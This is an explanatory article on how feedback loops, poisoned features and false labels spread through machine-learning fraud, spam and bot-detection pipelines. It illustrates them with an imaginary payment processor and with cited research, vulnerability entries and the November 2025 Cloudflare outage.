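# Feedback loops in deployed machine-learning pipelines: how poisoned features and labels reach alerts, analysts and blocklists

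## How a detection system learns from its own decisions

Banks, email providers, antivirus companies and social platforms use machine-learning models to detect harmful activity. These models are programs that derive their rules from past examples, each with a recorded answer, such as whether a payment was fraudulent. The model scores each new case, and the company uses the score to decide whether to let the case through, pass it to a person or refuse it. The company adds the results to the next set of examples and periodically retrains the model. The whole chain, from recorded activity to retraining data, is called a detection pipeline.

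Companies retrain their detection models because behaviour changes. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues list changing habits as one of three difficulties in the field, along with the rarity of fraud and the delay in learning which transactions were fraudulent. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), staff of the travel site Booking.com, write in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that online businesses have enough computing power to retrain every day. But when a system retrains, its past decisions help determine its new training examples. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) call this an "ML model feedback loop" in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*. An error that enters the loop, by accident or on purpose, can return as training data.

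### One payment, stage by stage

Pellow, an imaginary company, processes card payments for online shops. One evening a customer named Ines, who is travelling abroad, legitimately buys a €310 camera lens from her hotel room.

Pellow first records an event with the card, amount, shop, email address, internet address and time. It then checks these details against its blocklist, a list of cards, accounts and addresses that it refuses automatically. Ines's card is not on the list. Simple checks like this usually come first because they are fast. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes a five-layer design in which the terminal and the blocking rules act within milliseconds, scoring rules and a model follow in near real time, and human investigators come last.

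Pellow's software then turns the event into features, the measured traits that the model takes as input. Michael Manapat, then a manager at the payment company Stripe, gave typical examples in his conference talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*: whether the buyer's internet address is in the country that issued the card, whether that address belongs to a known anonymising service, and how many payments on the card failed in the past day. Stripe's model used thousands of features. Ines does badly on two of Manapat's examples because she is abroad and has just mistyped her security code twice. Another feature compares the price with her average payment over 30 days, which is €42. That average is an aggregated feature, computed from many past events, so anyone who can add events can change it. If her month held ten payments, another ten of €300 each would raise the average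 to €171, and a €310 lens would stand out much less.

The model converts all this into a score of 71 out of 99. What happens to a payment depends on thresholds, the cut-off scores that somebody has chosen for each action. Pellow takes its two thresholds from Stripe's current documentation, *Transaction risk prevention*, where 65 marks elevated risk and 75 marks high risk. Stripe blocks high-risk payments by default and lets elevated-risk ones through, with a review queue for merchants on some plans. Pellow is stricter and holds every payment between the two thresholds until a person has reviewed it. Deng (2026) analyses the same three-way split into approve, review and block in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*. At 71, Ines's payment becomes an alert, a case that the system passes to a person or another program for a decision.

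Wherever Pellow sets its thresholds, it will make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is something legitimate that the system flags or blocks, which loses a sale or a customer's goodwill, or wastes an analyst's time. A false negative is something harmful that gets through. Fraud is rare, at about 1 payment in 1,000 according to Stripe's *How we built it*, so false positives are hard to keep down. At that rate, a million payments would include 1,000 frauds. A model that wrongly flagged 1% of the honest payments would produce almost 10,000 false positives, about ten for every fraud it could catch.

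An analyst opens the alert two hours later. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) gives a range for this delay of a few minutes to several days, depending on how risky the alert looks. She sees a foreign address, two failed attempts and a product that thieves like to resell, and she wrongly records the alert's disposition, or verdict, as "fraud".

Pellow cancels the order and adds Ines's card and email address to the blocklist, along with her other card, which she has never used abroad. Stripe's *Lists* describes a similar design. When a merchant refunds a payment and reports it as fraudulent, the same action adds the card, the customer's other cards and any associated email address to the block lists, including addresses that appear in a free-text description field. The disposition also becomes a label, the recorded answer from which the model will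 learn. Stripe likewise sends merchants' fraud reports to its models.

Other labels come from outside the system, when cardholders dispute charges they don't recognise and card issuers pass the disputes on. Tax and colleagues estimate that this takes days to weeks. Manapat allows for the lag by leaving a 60-day gap between the newest payments in the training data and the day of training. Pellow does the same, and treats an accepted payment as legitimate if 60 days pass without a dispute.

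At the next retraining, Ines's features go into the training data with the label "fraud". One bad row among a million is usually harmless, but the effect of false fraud labels depends on how many true frauds the data contains. If there are only 1,000, then 100 false fraud labels make up 0.01% of the payments but one in eleven of the model's fraud examples. If many of those 100 are travellers who mistyped a code, the new model may well score the next such traveller above 75, and no analyst will see the case.

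### Who can reach each stage

| Stage | What it writes | Who or what reads it | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A record of the payment | Feature software, analysts | Anyone who pays, including with a stolen card |
| Features | A row of measured traits | The model, hand-written rules, the training data | Customers through their behaviour; suppliers of outside data, such as lists of anonymising services |
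| Score | A number from 0 to 99 | The threshold step | Outsiders only indirectly, through features or earlier training data |
| Threshold | Accept, review or refuse | The payment network, the alert queue | Staff; merchants who complain |
| Alert | A case in a queue | Analysts | Anyone who can make payments look suspicious |
| Disposition | A verdict | The blocklist, the label store | Analysts; customers and merchants who supply evidence |
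| Blocklist entry | A card, email or internet address | The check on every new payment | Merchants through fraud reports; outside lists of stolen cards |
| Label | "Fraud" or "legitimate" | The training job | Cardholders, merchants, card issuers, analysts |
| Retraining | A new model | The scoring step | Everyone above; insiders with access to the stored data |

*Development-time threats*, from the security organisation OWASP, lists ways to tamper with training data. An attacker can alter the data in storage, in transit or at a supplier, or can feed false entries into the running service, for instance by posting reviews from fake accounts. Insiders are well placed for several of these. Tampering with storage requires a break-in or a job at the company, but anyone who uses the product can submit false entries, so the right-hand column lists mostly customers and merchants rather than hackers.

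Ordinary use limits what an attacker can do. Tax and colleagues point out that fraudsters can set a feature's value only through their behavior, and some combinations of values may be expensive or impossible to produce.

Outside feeds create a different kind of exposure because the company that acts on the data did not collect it. *Risk lists*, documentation from Adyen, another large payment processor, describes a global list of card and account numbers that the card networks have reported as stolen or fraudulent. Adyen blocks any match before authorisation, but the entry does not appear in the merchant's own block list, so a merchant who checks there to find out why a good customer's payments keep failing could find nothing.

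### Poisoning and evasion

Suppose a thief has a stolen card and wants €900 worth of goods. He places twenty orders of €45 over a fortnight, each close to the cardholder's usual spending. This is evasion, because the thief shapes the input to make the current decision wrong without changing the model. Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from in order to change its later behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, separates the two by timing. Evasion happens at the deployment stage, when a trained model is applied to new cases, and poisoning happens at the training stage.

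In a pipeline that retrains on its own traffic, the two stages overlap. If the cardholder never notices the twenty payments, Pellow will label them all legitimate after 60 days, and the next model will learn from them. Payments that evaded detection will then poison the training data, whether or not the thief intended this. Vassilev and colleagues describe a deliberate version. Operators of industrial plants often retrain their attack detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes in the equipment. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so the real attack later goes unnoticed.

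It also matters whether the attacker controls the labels. In label flipping, the attacker supplies examples with wrong labels, as when a dishonest merchant reports honest payments as fraud. Vassilev and colleagues caution that degrading a whole model may require flipping a large share of the labels, though far fewer can be enough to change the result for a few chosen cases. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies only the example, and someone else labels it. In malware scanning, for example, anyone can submit a file to a shared analysis platform, where antivirus signatures or other outside methods provide the label.

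### What the attacker wants

An attacker may try to make harmful activity look normal, or legitimate activity look harmful. Bursztein (2018), who had seen both in practice, calls the first "model skewing" and the second "feedback weaponization" in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on Google's anti-abuse work.

A fraudster who wants to look normal mainly manipulates features and "legitimate" labels. He can build up a history of large, unremarkable purchases to raise the averages, or choose victims who rarely read their statements so that no dispute arrives. He can also target allowlists, whose entries the system accepts without the usual checks. Stripe limits entries on its default card allowlists to 30 days because stale ones let fraudsters operate without restrictions. When this kind of attack works, the system raises no alert, no analyst reviews the transaction,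 and Pellow's 60-day rule labels it legitimate by default.

An attacker who wants an honest shop or customer to look harmful targets reports, alerts, dispositions and blocklists. The attacker doesn't have to wait for retraining, because a false report can add an entry to a blocklist the same day. The damage to the model comes later. Victims tend to notice, and a complaint gives the company a chance to correct the mistake, so in that respect this attack is easier to catch than skewing.

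NIST's categories don't correspond one-to-one with these aims. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks on availability, which make a system generally useless, from attacks on integrity, which make it produce the particular results the attacker wants. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a spam filter on "spam" messages containing many words from legitimate mail. The filter began to reject good mail, and Vassilev and colleagues class this as an availability attack because the harm was indiscriminate. If the researchers had used the same method to block one company's newsletters, it would have been an integrity attack.

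### Missing outcomes

Ines comes home and tries to buy €60 worth of books with her second card. Pellow refuses the payment because the card is on the blocklist. If the payment had gone through, she would not have disputed it, and after 60 days Pellow would have had a "legitimate" label that counted against its earlier mistake. That label is now a missing outcome, a result nobody observes because the system blocked the event.

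Cardholders can correct false negatives, though slowly, by reading their statements and disputing fraudulent payments. A wrongful refusal comes to light only if the customer complains, and many will use another card or another shop instead. Pellow also has no good way to treat refused payments when it retrains. Tax and colleagues argue that they cannot count as labelled, since there is only a suspicion of fraud and no documented evidence. Leaving them out removes exactly the cases that could have exposed Pellow's errors, while labelling them all as fraud treats unconfirmed suspicions as proof.

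Manapat uses invented figures to show how many honest payments a company could block without knowing it. Out of a million payments, 100,000 score above the blocking threshold. The company lets a random 5% of those through, and of these 5,000 payments, 1,000 turn out to be honest. The other 4,000 are frauds that the company knowingly accepted. This suggests about 20,000 of the 100,000 were honest, and a company that had blocked them all would have no record of it. Stripe now does something similar, altering the reported risk score on a small subset of payments to measure its models and obtain data for new ones.

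A better model would still need such sampling. Deng proves that when the outcomes of automated decisions have not come in, the available records are equally consistent with every decision being right and every decision being wrong, unless one makes an assumption about the unseen outcomes. Deng's method combines random audits with a stated limit on how fast the error rate can change while the audit results arrive.

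### Three kinds of evidence

Evidence about errors in these pipelines comes from experiments, real attacks and accidents, which support different conclusions. In a controlled experiment, researchers plant the error themselves and can count its effects, but they also choose the conditions, often in the attacker's favor. The spam-filter experiment, for example, assumed an attacker who knew the algorithm, the features and the training data. Records of real attacks mostly cover a single link in the pipeline. Bursztein reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by marking spam as "not spam". These attempts show that attackers target labels, but not how far a false label travels through the pipeline. Accidents, such as a faulty feature or a mistaken blocklist entry, can show an error passing through several links without an attacker, but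 an accident alone doesn't show whether someone could have caused the same chain of errors deliberately.

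## What the technical-debt literature says about feedback loops

Engineers who maintain machine-learning systems treat feedback loops as a maintenance problem, one of several ways in which a small change in one part of a system causes trouble in another. The standard account is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015). Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014) made much the same case in a workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt*, whose abstract lists hidden feedback loops and undeclared consumers among the risks.

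Technical debt is a metaphor that Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the long-term consequences of moving quickly in software. A shortcut saves a team time now but makes later changes take more work until somebody repairs it. Like taking out a loan, this can be sensible. Sculley and colleagues worry mainly about debt that nobody has noticed. They think machine-learning systems accumulate it especially easily because data as well as code determines what the systems do. For example, an engineer could read every line of Pellow's code and still not know why it refuses so many travellers.

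### Entanglement and correction cascades

A model combines its features, so none is independent of the rest. If the typical values of one feature change, retraining may change the weights of all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", or CACE. They also apply the principle to learning settings and the selection of training data.

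Suppose a feature in Pellow's training data marks 2,000 payments as coming through anonymising services, and 100 of these are frauds, a rate of 5%. The supplier of the list of such services then adds the networks of several hotel chains by mistake, which brings in 8,000 honest payments by travellers. The feature now marks 10,000 payments with the same 100 frauds, a rate of 1%. At the next retraining, the model gives the feature less weight and may give more weight to other signs of those frauds, such as failed payment attempts. Customers who mistype a security code then get higher scores, even if they weren't using a hotel network.

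A correction cascade begins when a team needs a slightly different model and builds a small one on top of an existing one. Suppose Pellow's general model scores foreign buyers about ten points too high. Many honest people buy concert tickets from abroad, so the ticket team trains a second model that takes the general score as input and learns to subtract ten. Another team then builds a third model on the second. When Pellow repairs the general model, the ticket model still subtracts ten, and a thief abroad whose payment should score 70 gets 60 and passes without review. Fixing a cause of false positives in the general model has therefore created false negatives in the ticket model. Sculley and colleagues call the end state an "improvement deadlock", in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse.

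### Undeclared consumers and data dependencies

Pellow writes its scores to a log. The refund software reads that log and requires identity documents from any customer with a score above 60. This makes the refund software an undeclared consumer, meaning that it uses the model's output without the model's owners knowing. Sculley and colleagues warn that undeclared consumers make any change to the model risky, even an improvement, and can create feedback loops. Here, some customers with a faulty lens to return give up on providing the documents and dispute the charge with their bank instead. Pellow records each dispute as fraud, so the next model learns to treat similar customers as fraudsters.

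Models also depend on outside data. Programmers have tools for tracing dependencies in code, but Sculley and colleagues found far fewer for tracing dependencies in data. They call a data dependency unstable if the input's behaviour can change over time, perhaps because it comes from another model that retrains or because a different team owns it. Correcting an input can do as much damage as introducing an error if the receiving model has adapted to the old, wrong values. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that renames some fields in its transaction records and adds new categories. Its fraud model misreads the new records, and false positives surge.

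An underutilized dependency is a feature that the model could do without. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a company that changes its product numbers and keeps both the old and new numbers as features. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, though the model still relies on them for older products. Pellow could make the same mistake with its shop category codes, and the model would then handle every long-established shop as if it were unfamiliar. Teams end up with such features when they add a whole bundle under deadline pressure, when they accept a tiny gain in accuracy, or when newer features make older ones redundant.

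### Direct, hidden and gradual loops

In a direct feedback loop, a model's decisions determine which data it is later trained on, as Pellow's refusals do. Sculley and colleagues write that the theoretically correct solution is a bandit algorithm, which deliberately tries uncertain options to find out what happens, but that these algorithms may not cope with the huge number of possible actions in many real systems. Pellow can only accept, review or refuse, so that objection mostly doesn't apply to it. Its difficulty is that it would have to accept some frauds to find out what happens, as the company in Manapat's example had to accept 4,000.

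In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other's data through the outside world. Sculley and colleagues imagine two investment companies whose models predict share prices. A bug in one model changes that company's trades, the trades move the market, and the other model learns from the resulting prices. Something similar can happen with card payments. Suppose Pellow wrongly refuses an honest customer, who then tries the same card at three shops that use other processors. The issuing bank's own fraud model gives this burst of attempts a high score, and the bank begins to decline the card. When the customer returns to a shop that uses Pellow, his payments fail there too, and each failure raises the count of failed payments that Pellow's model uses as a feature. Pellow and the bank now each have evidence that seems to confirm their suspicion, and neither can inspect the other's model.

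Sculley and colleagues say that all these loops are harder to detect and address when they work gradually, as can happen when a company updates its models infrequently. They give no measurements, but invented numbers can illustrate the point. Suppose Pellow retrains monthly and, as before, leaves out the latest 60 days. A wrong verdict then takes two to three months to reach a model, and any errors that model causes take another two to three months to reach a later one. Suppose Pellow also refuses 2% of payments and has an alarm that sounds if the figure moves by more than 0.2 percentage points in a month. A bad retraining that raised the figure to 3% would set off the alarm immediately. A loop that added 0.05 points a month would never set it off, although after two years Pellow would be refusing 3.2%. By then its mix of shops and customers would also have changed, and it would be hard to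 tell how much of the rise was a mistake.

### How much evidence there is

*Hidden Technical Debt* is an essay based on engineering experience at Google, and it credits colleagues for "accumulated folk wisdom". It contains no experiment and doesn't discuss attackers. It also doesn't report how often feedback loops occurred in Google's systems or what they cost. The only loss it quantifies is the $465 million that the trading company Knight Capital lost in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code rather than a loop. Sculley and colleagues knew about adversaries, since they cite Sculley's earlier work on detecting adversarial advertisements, but they use it only for engineering points such as how to set thresholds.

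Later studies have catalogued and extended these ideas more than they have tested them. Tukur and colleagues reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 types of debt. They list nine sources for hidden feedback loops, including the 2015 paper, compared with six for undeclared consumers, four for correction cascades and 27 for poor or badly tracked data. These counts measure how often researchers write about a problem, which may differ from how often it occurs. They also use "hidden feedback loop" more broadly than the 2015 paper, to mean any case in which a model's outputs unintentionally influence its later inputs. Their example is a recommender system that narrows its own training data, which would count as a direct loop in the 2015 paper.

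Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, used a focus group to refine a list of 34 possible causes of debt to 30. Fourteen of the 24 causes they classed as highly relevant concerned data preparation. This finding fits the 2015 paper's emphasis on data dependencies, though it rests on judgement rather than measurements of running systems.

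Companies now often build on models that somebody else runs, so the change that sets off CACE can come from outside the company. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build AI agents for software engineering and surveyed another 80. Interviewees described an effect that Lyu and colleagues call "change nothing, change everything", in which a provider updates its model and the system built around it behaves differently, although the system's own developers have changed nothing. This is a severe form of unstable data dependency. If Pellow used an outside language model to turn order notes into a feature, the feature's meaning could change overnight with no entry in Pellow's change log.

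*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects that the "debt" metaphor implies a team could one day be free of it, whereas feedback loops are inherent in applied machine learning. This seems right for direct loops in fraud detection, because a system that refuses payments will always affect which outcomes it can observe. The objection is less convincing for undeclared consumers, because Pellow could restrict access to its log tomorrow, and the refund software would then need permission to read it.

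### What changes when somebody causes the error

Entanglement works the same way whether or not anyone intends the first change. In the hotel example, a supplier's mistake made the anonymising-service feature less informative. A fraud ring could get the same effect by sending thousands of small, legitimate purchases through such services, which would also change the weights of features it had never touched. But the ring couldn't choose which features the model would rely on instead. If the model began to rely more on failed attempts, the ring would find it harder to test which stolen card numbers still worked.

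The advice on data dependencies needs more revision. Sculley and colleagues ask how likely a signal is to change unexpectedly, but a defender also has to ask who can write to it. A list that has been steady for years may accept entries from anyone who files a report. Their case for removing features that add little accuracy is also weaker against an attacker. Among honest buyers, the country a customer types into a form nearly always matches the country where the card was issued, so either feature looks dispensable. But a thief can type any country he likes and can't change where a stolen card was issued. If Pellow dropped the issuing country because it was redundant in ordinary traffic, it would be keeping the feature that is easy to fake.

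Undeclared consumers widen the damage from an attack just as they do from an accident, and outsiders may discover them before the model's owners do. For example, a merchant who hears from several customers that they were asked for documents could work out that the refund software depends on the fraud score. Correction cascades matter mostly after an attack. If Pellow removes the poisoned examples and retrains its general model, the ticket model will still be correcting for the poisoned version.

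The account of direct loops changes most when an attacker is involved. Sculley and colleagues treat these loops as a statistical problem about which examples reach the training data, and say that some randomisation can reduce it. But accepting a random share of suspicious payments helps only if nobody manipulates the resulting labels. A thief could use his own card to make purchases that resemble fraud and then not dispute them. Those that Pellow let through would be labelled legitimate, and the next model would be more likely to accept real fraud.

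An attacker can also control the pace. The speed of an accidental loop depends on the retraining schedule and the customers, whereas an attacker who guesses Pellow's alarm limit can stay below it. Going slowly means he must make more purchases and avoid discovery for longer. Unlike an accidental fault, he can also respond to repairs by looking for another way in after Pellow has corrected a faulty feature. The 2015 paper doesn't account for what an attacker knows, can reach and can afford, and any estimate of the risk to Pellow would need all of these.

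### Where a decision re-enters the pipeline

Direct and hidden loops differ in whether a second system is involved. Pagan and colleagues instead classify loops by the part of the pipeline that a decision alters. They checked their five categories against 24 papers on feedback loops, many of them about fairness in lending, hiring, policing and similar decisions.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example at Pellow |
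|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes to the system at all | Travellers stop using Pellow's shops after a refusal |
| Individual | A person's real characteristics or conduct | Fraud rises at shops whose payments Pellow seldom reviews |
| Feature | The measured traits | A refusal adds to the card's count of failed payments |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A review delays an order, and the annoyed buyer disputes the charge |
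| Model | The data used for training | Refused payments never get a "legitimate" label |

The model loop is what Sculley and colleagues call a direct loop. Their hidden loops have no separate row because they can re-enter at several points. The one involving the customer's bank, for example, came back to Pellow as a feature. Feature loops can be much faster than the others. A refusal in the morning can raise a customer's score that afternoon without retraining, whereas an outcome loop closes only when the company reuses the recorded outcome.

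Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop on a platform that recommends content to 1,000 users in two groups. In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed, so one group shrank from 504 users to 89. In the feature loop, the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the error almost disappeared because recommendations kept producing new, accurate measurements. In the model loop, predictions for the group that rarely got recommendations stayed poor for a long time and improved only because measurement noise led the system to recommend content to a few of its members. These results depend on rules that the researchers chose, but they show that a loop can correct an error if it keeps bringing in accurate information, which a card on Pellow's blocklist doesn't provide.

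Pagan and colleagues avoid sorting loops into "positive" and "negative" because engineers use those words for amplifying and dampening, while other writers use them for good and bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adopts their five categories and adds a narrower term, "self-fulfilling", for a loop in which a model prompts decisions that confirm its predictions. Pellow has such a loop if its analysts tend to agree with high scores and the model then learns from their verdicts.

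Any of the five could become what Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial feedback loop, in which people respond strategically to past decisions to get better ones. A student who learns that a college relies on test scores may study the subject, which changes the student's real ability and makes the loop an individual one. Another student may only practise the test, which changes a feature. Pagan and colleagues admit that the two are often hard to tell apart. The thief who splits €900 into twenty ordinary-looking orders changes features without becoming more honest.

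In the literature they reviewed, Pagan and colleagues found adversarial examples only of individual and feature loops. They found none of the model loop, although they note that data poisoning is closely related to it because both alter the training data. Their search concentrated on fairness research, so security researchers may well have studied such cases under other names. Their definition covers people who want better decisions for themselves, but not those who want worse decisions for somebody else, such as a merchant who reports a rival's honest customers as fraudsters.

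## How corrupted features spread to every system that reads them

A false feature value can change a model's next decision, whereas a false label has no effect on the model until it is retrained. How far the damage spreads depends on how the company computes the feature, where it stores the result and how many systems use it.

### From raw events to features

In the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline feature transformation*, each simulated payment has six fields: an ID number, a time, an amount, a customer, a terminal (the shop's card machine) and a label showing whether it was fraudulent. The Handbook turns these into 14 features. Two flag payments made at night or on a weekend. Six give the customer's number of payments and average amount over the past 1, 7 and 30 days. The other six give the number of payments at the terminal and the share that were fraudulent, over windows of the same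 lengths.

The terminal's fraud rate is a simple reputation score that turns labels into features. Because fraud takes time to come to light, the Handbook shifts the terminal's windows back by a week. Suppose a small shop takes 40 payments a week through Pellow, and customers falsely report four of them as fraud. Once the week's delay has passed, the shop's seven-day fraud rate goes from zero to 10%, and every honest customer there looks riskier, even without any retraining.

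Many features combine several tables. A join matches records from two tables by something they share, as when Pellow looks up each payment's internet address in its list of anonymising services. A mistake in the join can make some payments drop out or lose a value without causing an error message. Uber's *D3* (2023), an engineering post about how the company monitors its data, lists faulty joins among the causes of incomplete data.

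Other features cover the behaviour of many people at once. Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up traffic for a large number of websites, uses a model to tell human visitors from automated programs, or bots. Its early models looked only at traits of individual requests, which senders could easily fake, so Cloudflare added features computed across many requests in a sliding time window. Cloudflare's *Advancing Threat Intelligence* (2024) describes several that cover the last hour of traffic on its whole network. One measures the share of requests with a given fingerprint, a code that identifies a type of client software, that came from browsers. To control this share, an attacker would have to outweigh everyone else with the same fingerprint instead of just editing his own request. That is hard for a popular browser but could be easy for an obscure program.

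Companies with many features often keep them in a feature store, a central system that computes them and supplies them to models. *FeatInsight* (2025) reports that one bank's fraud detection used 784 features designed in a single such system. According to *Managing ML Pipelines* (2021), a team usually defines a feature by uploading a database query and a refresh schedule, and the store updates the feature on that schedule. When a feature comes from a live stream of events, the store puts its value in an online store for live decisions and also logs it in an offline store for training data. A wrong value can therefore affect both today's scores and the next model.

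### How a few payments move an average

Ines, the customer with the camera lens, made ten payments in the month before her trip: €12, €18, €25, €30, €35, €39, €48, €55, €68 and €90. Their mean is €42, and their median, the midpoint when sorted by size, is €37. Suppose a thief with her card details makes some €300 payments so that a bigger purchase will look normal later.

| Added payments of €300 | Mean | Median |
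|---|---|---|
| 0 | €42 | €37 |
| 1 | €65 | €39 |
| 3 | €102 | €48 |
| 5 | €128 | €55 |
| 9 | €164 | €90 |
| 10 | €171 | €195 |

Adding k payments of value v to n payments with mean m moves the mean by k(v − m)/(n + k). The fewer payments a customer makes, the easier her mean is to move. The first customer in the Handbook's simulation made 91 payments in 30 days, with a mean of about 62. Three extra payments of 300, which more than double Ines's mean, would raise this customer's only to 69.

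The median resists outliers because it depends on how the payments rank by size, not on how large the largest ones are. A single payment of €3,000 would raise Ines's mean to €311, but her median would still be €39, the same as if the payment had been €300. This protection ends when the thief makes half the payments. At ten added payments, the median jumps to €195, which is higher than the mean.

Using the median would have drawbacks for Pellow. If Ines moves house and starts buying furniture, her median will stay low for longer than her mean, so she will get more false alerts. Pellow would also need the individual payments to calculate an exact median, while a mean needs only a running total and a count. Some features, such as the number of failed payments in the past day, have no median.

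The Handbook's code also adds the payment under examination before calculating the customer's average, so a large payment raises the average and looks less unusual. The €310 lens is 7.4 times Ines's average of €42, but only 4.7 times her average of €66 when the lens is included.

The arithmetic leaves out several obstacles that make it harder for a thief to move a feature this way. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that each stolen card costs money, so a thief wants to make few transactions. The card's existing history further limits the feature values he can produce. He usually can't see features such as a terminal's fraud rate. Even when a payment goes through, an investigator may block the card later, so he learns little from each success.

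These arguments are sensible, but Lunghi and colleagues didn't measure how much any of the obstacles would slow a thief. The arguments also apply mainly to stolen cards, because someone who plans to defraud shops through his own account knows its history and doesn't need to buy a card.

### Three ways to corrupt a feature

The thief who adds payments uses only the service's ordinary functions. An attacker can also corrupt an outside data source that feeds the pipeline, or gain access to the code or store that supplies the features.

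NVD's *CVE-2023-29218*, an entry in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities, describes groups of Twitter accounts that agreed to unfollow, mute, block and report a target. This lowered the reputation score that Twitter's recommendation algorithm gave the target, and according to the entry people did it "in the wild" in March and April 2023. They needed no special access. Twitter said the effect of these negative signals on ranking was a deliberate design choice, not a security flaw. A reputation score that ignored blocks and reports would be much less useful, but organised groups can manipulate any score that counts them. The entry documents an attack on only one link in a pipeline, in a system that ranks posts rather than detects fraud, and it gives no figures for how far scores fell.

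Malware scanners depend heavily on outside data. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 560,000 new malware samples a day. That is too many to examine by hand, so antivirus companies collect samples, extract features and retrain their models automatically. An attacker who gets specially made files into the samples may influence the next model without breaking into the company. The paper studies this as a research problem and doesn't document a criminal campaign. Outside data can also contain accidental errors. Uber lists third-party sources, whose quality it can't control, among the causes of its data problems.

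An attacker with access to the feature code or store would have the most control, because he could alter a feature for every customer at once without making a single payment. Recent flaws in Feast, an open-source feature store, show that such access is possible. In *CVE-2026-56121* (2026), Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates one of them 9.3 out of 10 for severity. In versions before 0.63.0, it let an attacker without a login run commands on the server that handles Feast's registry, its catalogue of feature definitions. To exploit another flaw, an attacker must be able to change certain configuration files. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-11157* lists data poisoning among that flaw's possible consequences. Both entries describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, which is weaker evidence than a recorded attack.

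A corrupted feature can go unnoticed for weeks, as an accident at Uber shows. An experiment in the company's app began to log fares differently, and one component of the fare went missing from 10% of sessions in major US cities. Uber used this data to train its fare models. A data scientist noticed the gap after 45 days.

Uber later simulated a larger fault of the same kind, in 30% of sessions, and found that the extra bookings from its fare model fell by 0.23%. It estimated that 45 days of the 10% fault would cost millions of dollars. Partial losses of data took Uber five times as long to detect, on average, as complete failures, so an attacker with access would do better to corrupt some rows than to delete them all.

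### Why several models fail together

Feature stores encourage teams to share features. *Managed Geo-Distributed Feature Store* (2023), by the Microsoft team that built Azure's feature store, says that reuse avoids redundant work and makes predictions consistent. One of its example features is the sum of a customer's transactions over 30 days. If that sum is wrong, the predictions that depend on it may well be consistently wrong.

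Suppose Pellow has separate models for stolen cards, dishonest refund claims and hijacked accounts, and each wrongly flags 2% of honest customers. If their mistakes were independent, all three would flag about eight in a million honest customers. But their mistakes aren't independent if all three use the same corrupted average. An analyst who sees three high scores could easily mistake them for three separate pieces of evidence when they all come from one bad number.

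A missing feature can have similar effects. When Cloudflare's servers took too long to look up features, some requests went to the models without them, which made both false positives and false negatives more likely.

Models can also pass errors to one another. *Root Causing Prediction Anomalies Using Explainable AI*, by Vishnampet, Shenoy and other engineers at Meta (2024), describes the company's advertising system, which may contain hundreds of models with thousands of features each. Some models take other models' outputs as features. The engineers explain that one corrupted feature can make a model overestimate people's interest in an ad, so the system shows the ad more often. People respond less than the model predicted, and their responses become labels for training the next version. The new training data therefore includes ads that the system would otherwise not have shown.

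Vishnampet and colleagues tried eleven kinds of corruption to test a method for finding corrupted features, and measured how far the average prediction moved. Doubling one numerical feature moved it by only 0.78%, but setting a categorical feature to the same value for everyone raised it by 9.27%. Losing features that normally mattered little usually changed the average prediction little, and a total loss of those in the less important half changed it by 0.12%.

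Two features from another model were an exception. They had barely affected predictions until an encoding fault made their values about 30,000 times larger, and the average prediction fell by 8.81%. A company that monitors only its most important features could miss a fault like this. These experiments concerned advertising, not fraud, where an attacker may care about only one account and an average can hide large errors in opposite directions.

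The source of such an error can be hard to find. Meta (2024) reports that a drop in prediction quality may originate several steps upstream of the model where it appears. This is one reason feature stores record lineage, or where each feature comes from. *FeatInsight* links every feature to its database and to the query that computes it, so engineers can trace a bad value to its source.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

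On 18 November 2025, a faulty feature file disrupted much of Cloudflare's network for about three hours. In a detailed account published the same day, Cloudflare (2025) said that no attack or other malicious activity had caused the disruption, directly or indirectly.

Requests to Cloudflare's customers pass through its proxy, which applies each website's security rules. Bot Management, part of the proxy, uses a model to score requests as human or automated. The model takes its features from a file that a database query regenerates every five minutes. Cloudflare sends each new file to all its machines, because bots change their behaviour quickly.

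At 11:05 UTC, Cloudflare changed the permissions on the database to gain finer control over its users' queries. Until then, a query for a table's columns had returned only those in a database named "default". Users could now also see the underlying tables in a second database. The query that built the feature file didn't specify a database, so it began to return duplicate rows.

The model used about 60 features, and the proxy had a limit of 200 because it set aside memory for features in advance. The new file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, although going from about 60 features to more than 200 would more than triple their number.

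Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it reached. The network repeatedly recovered and failed again. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by Cisco's network-monitoring service ThousandEyes, explains that the same outside test of the same website might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Eventually every part of the database had the new permissions, and all the files were bad.

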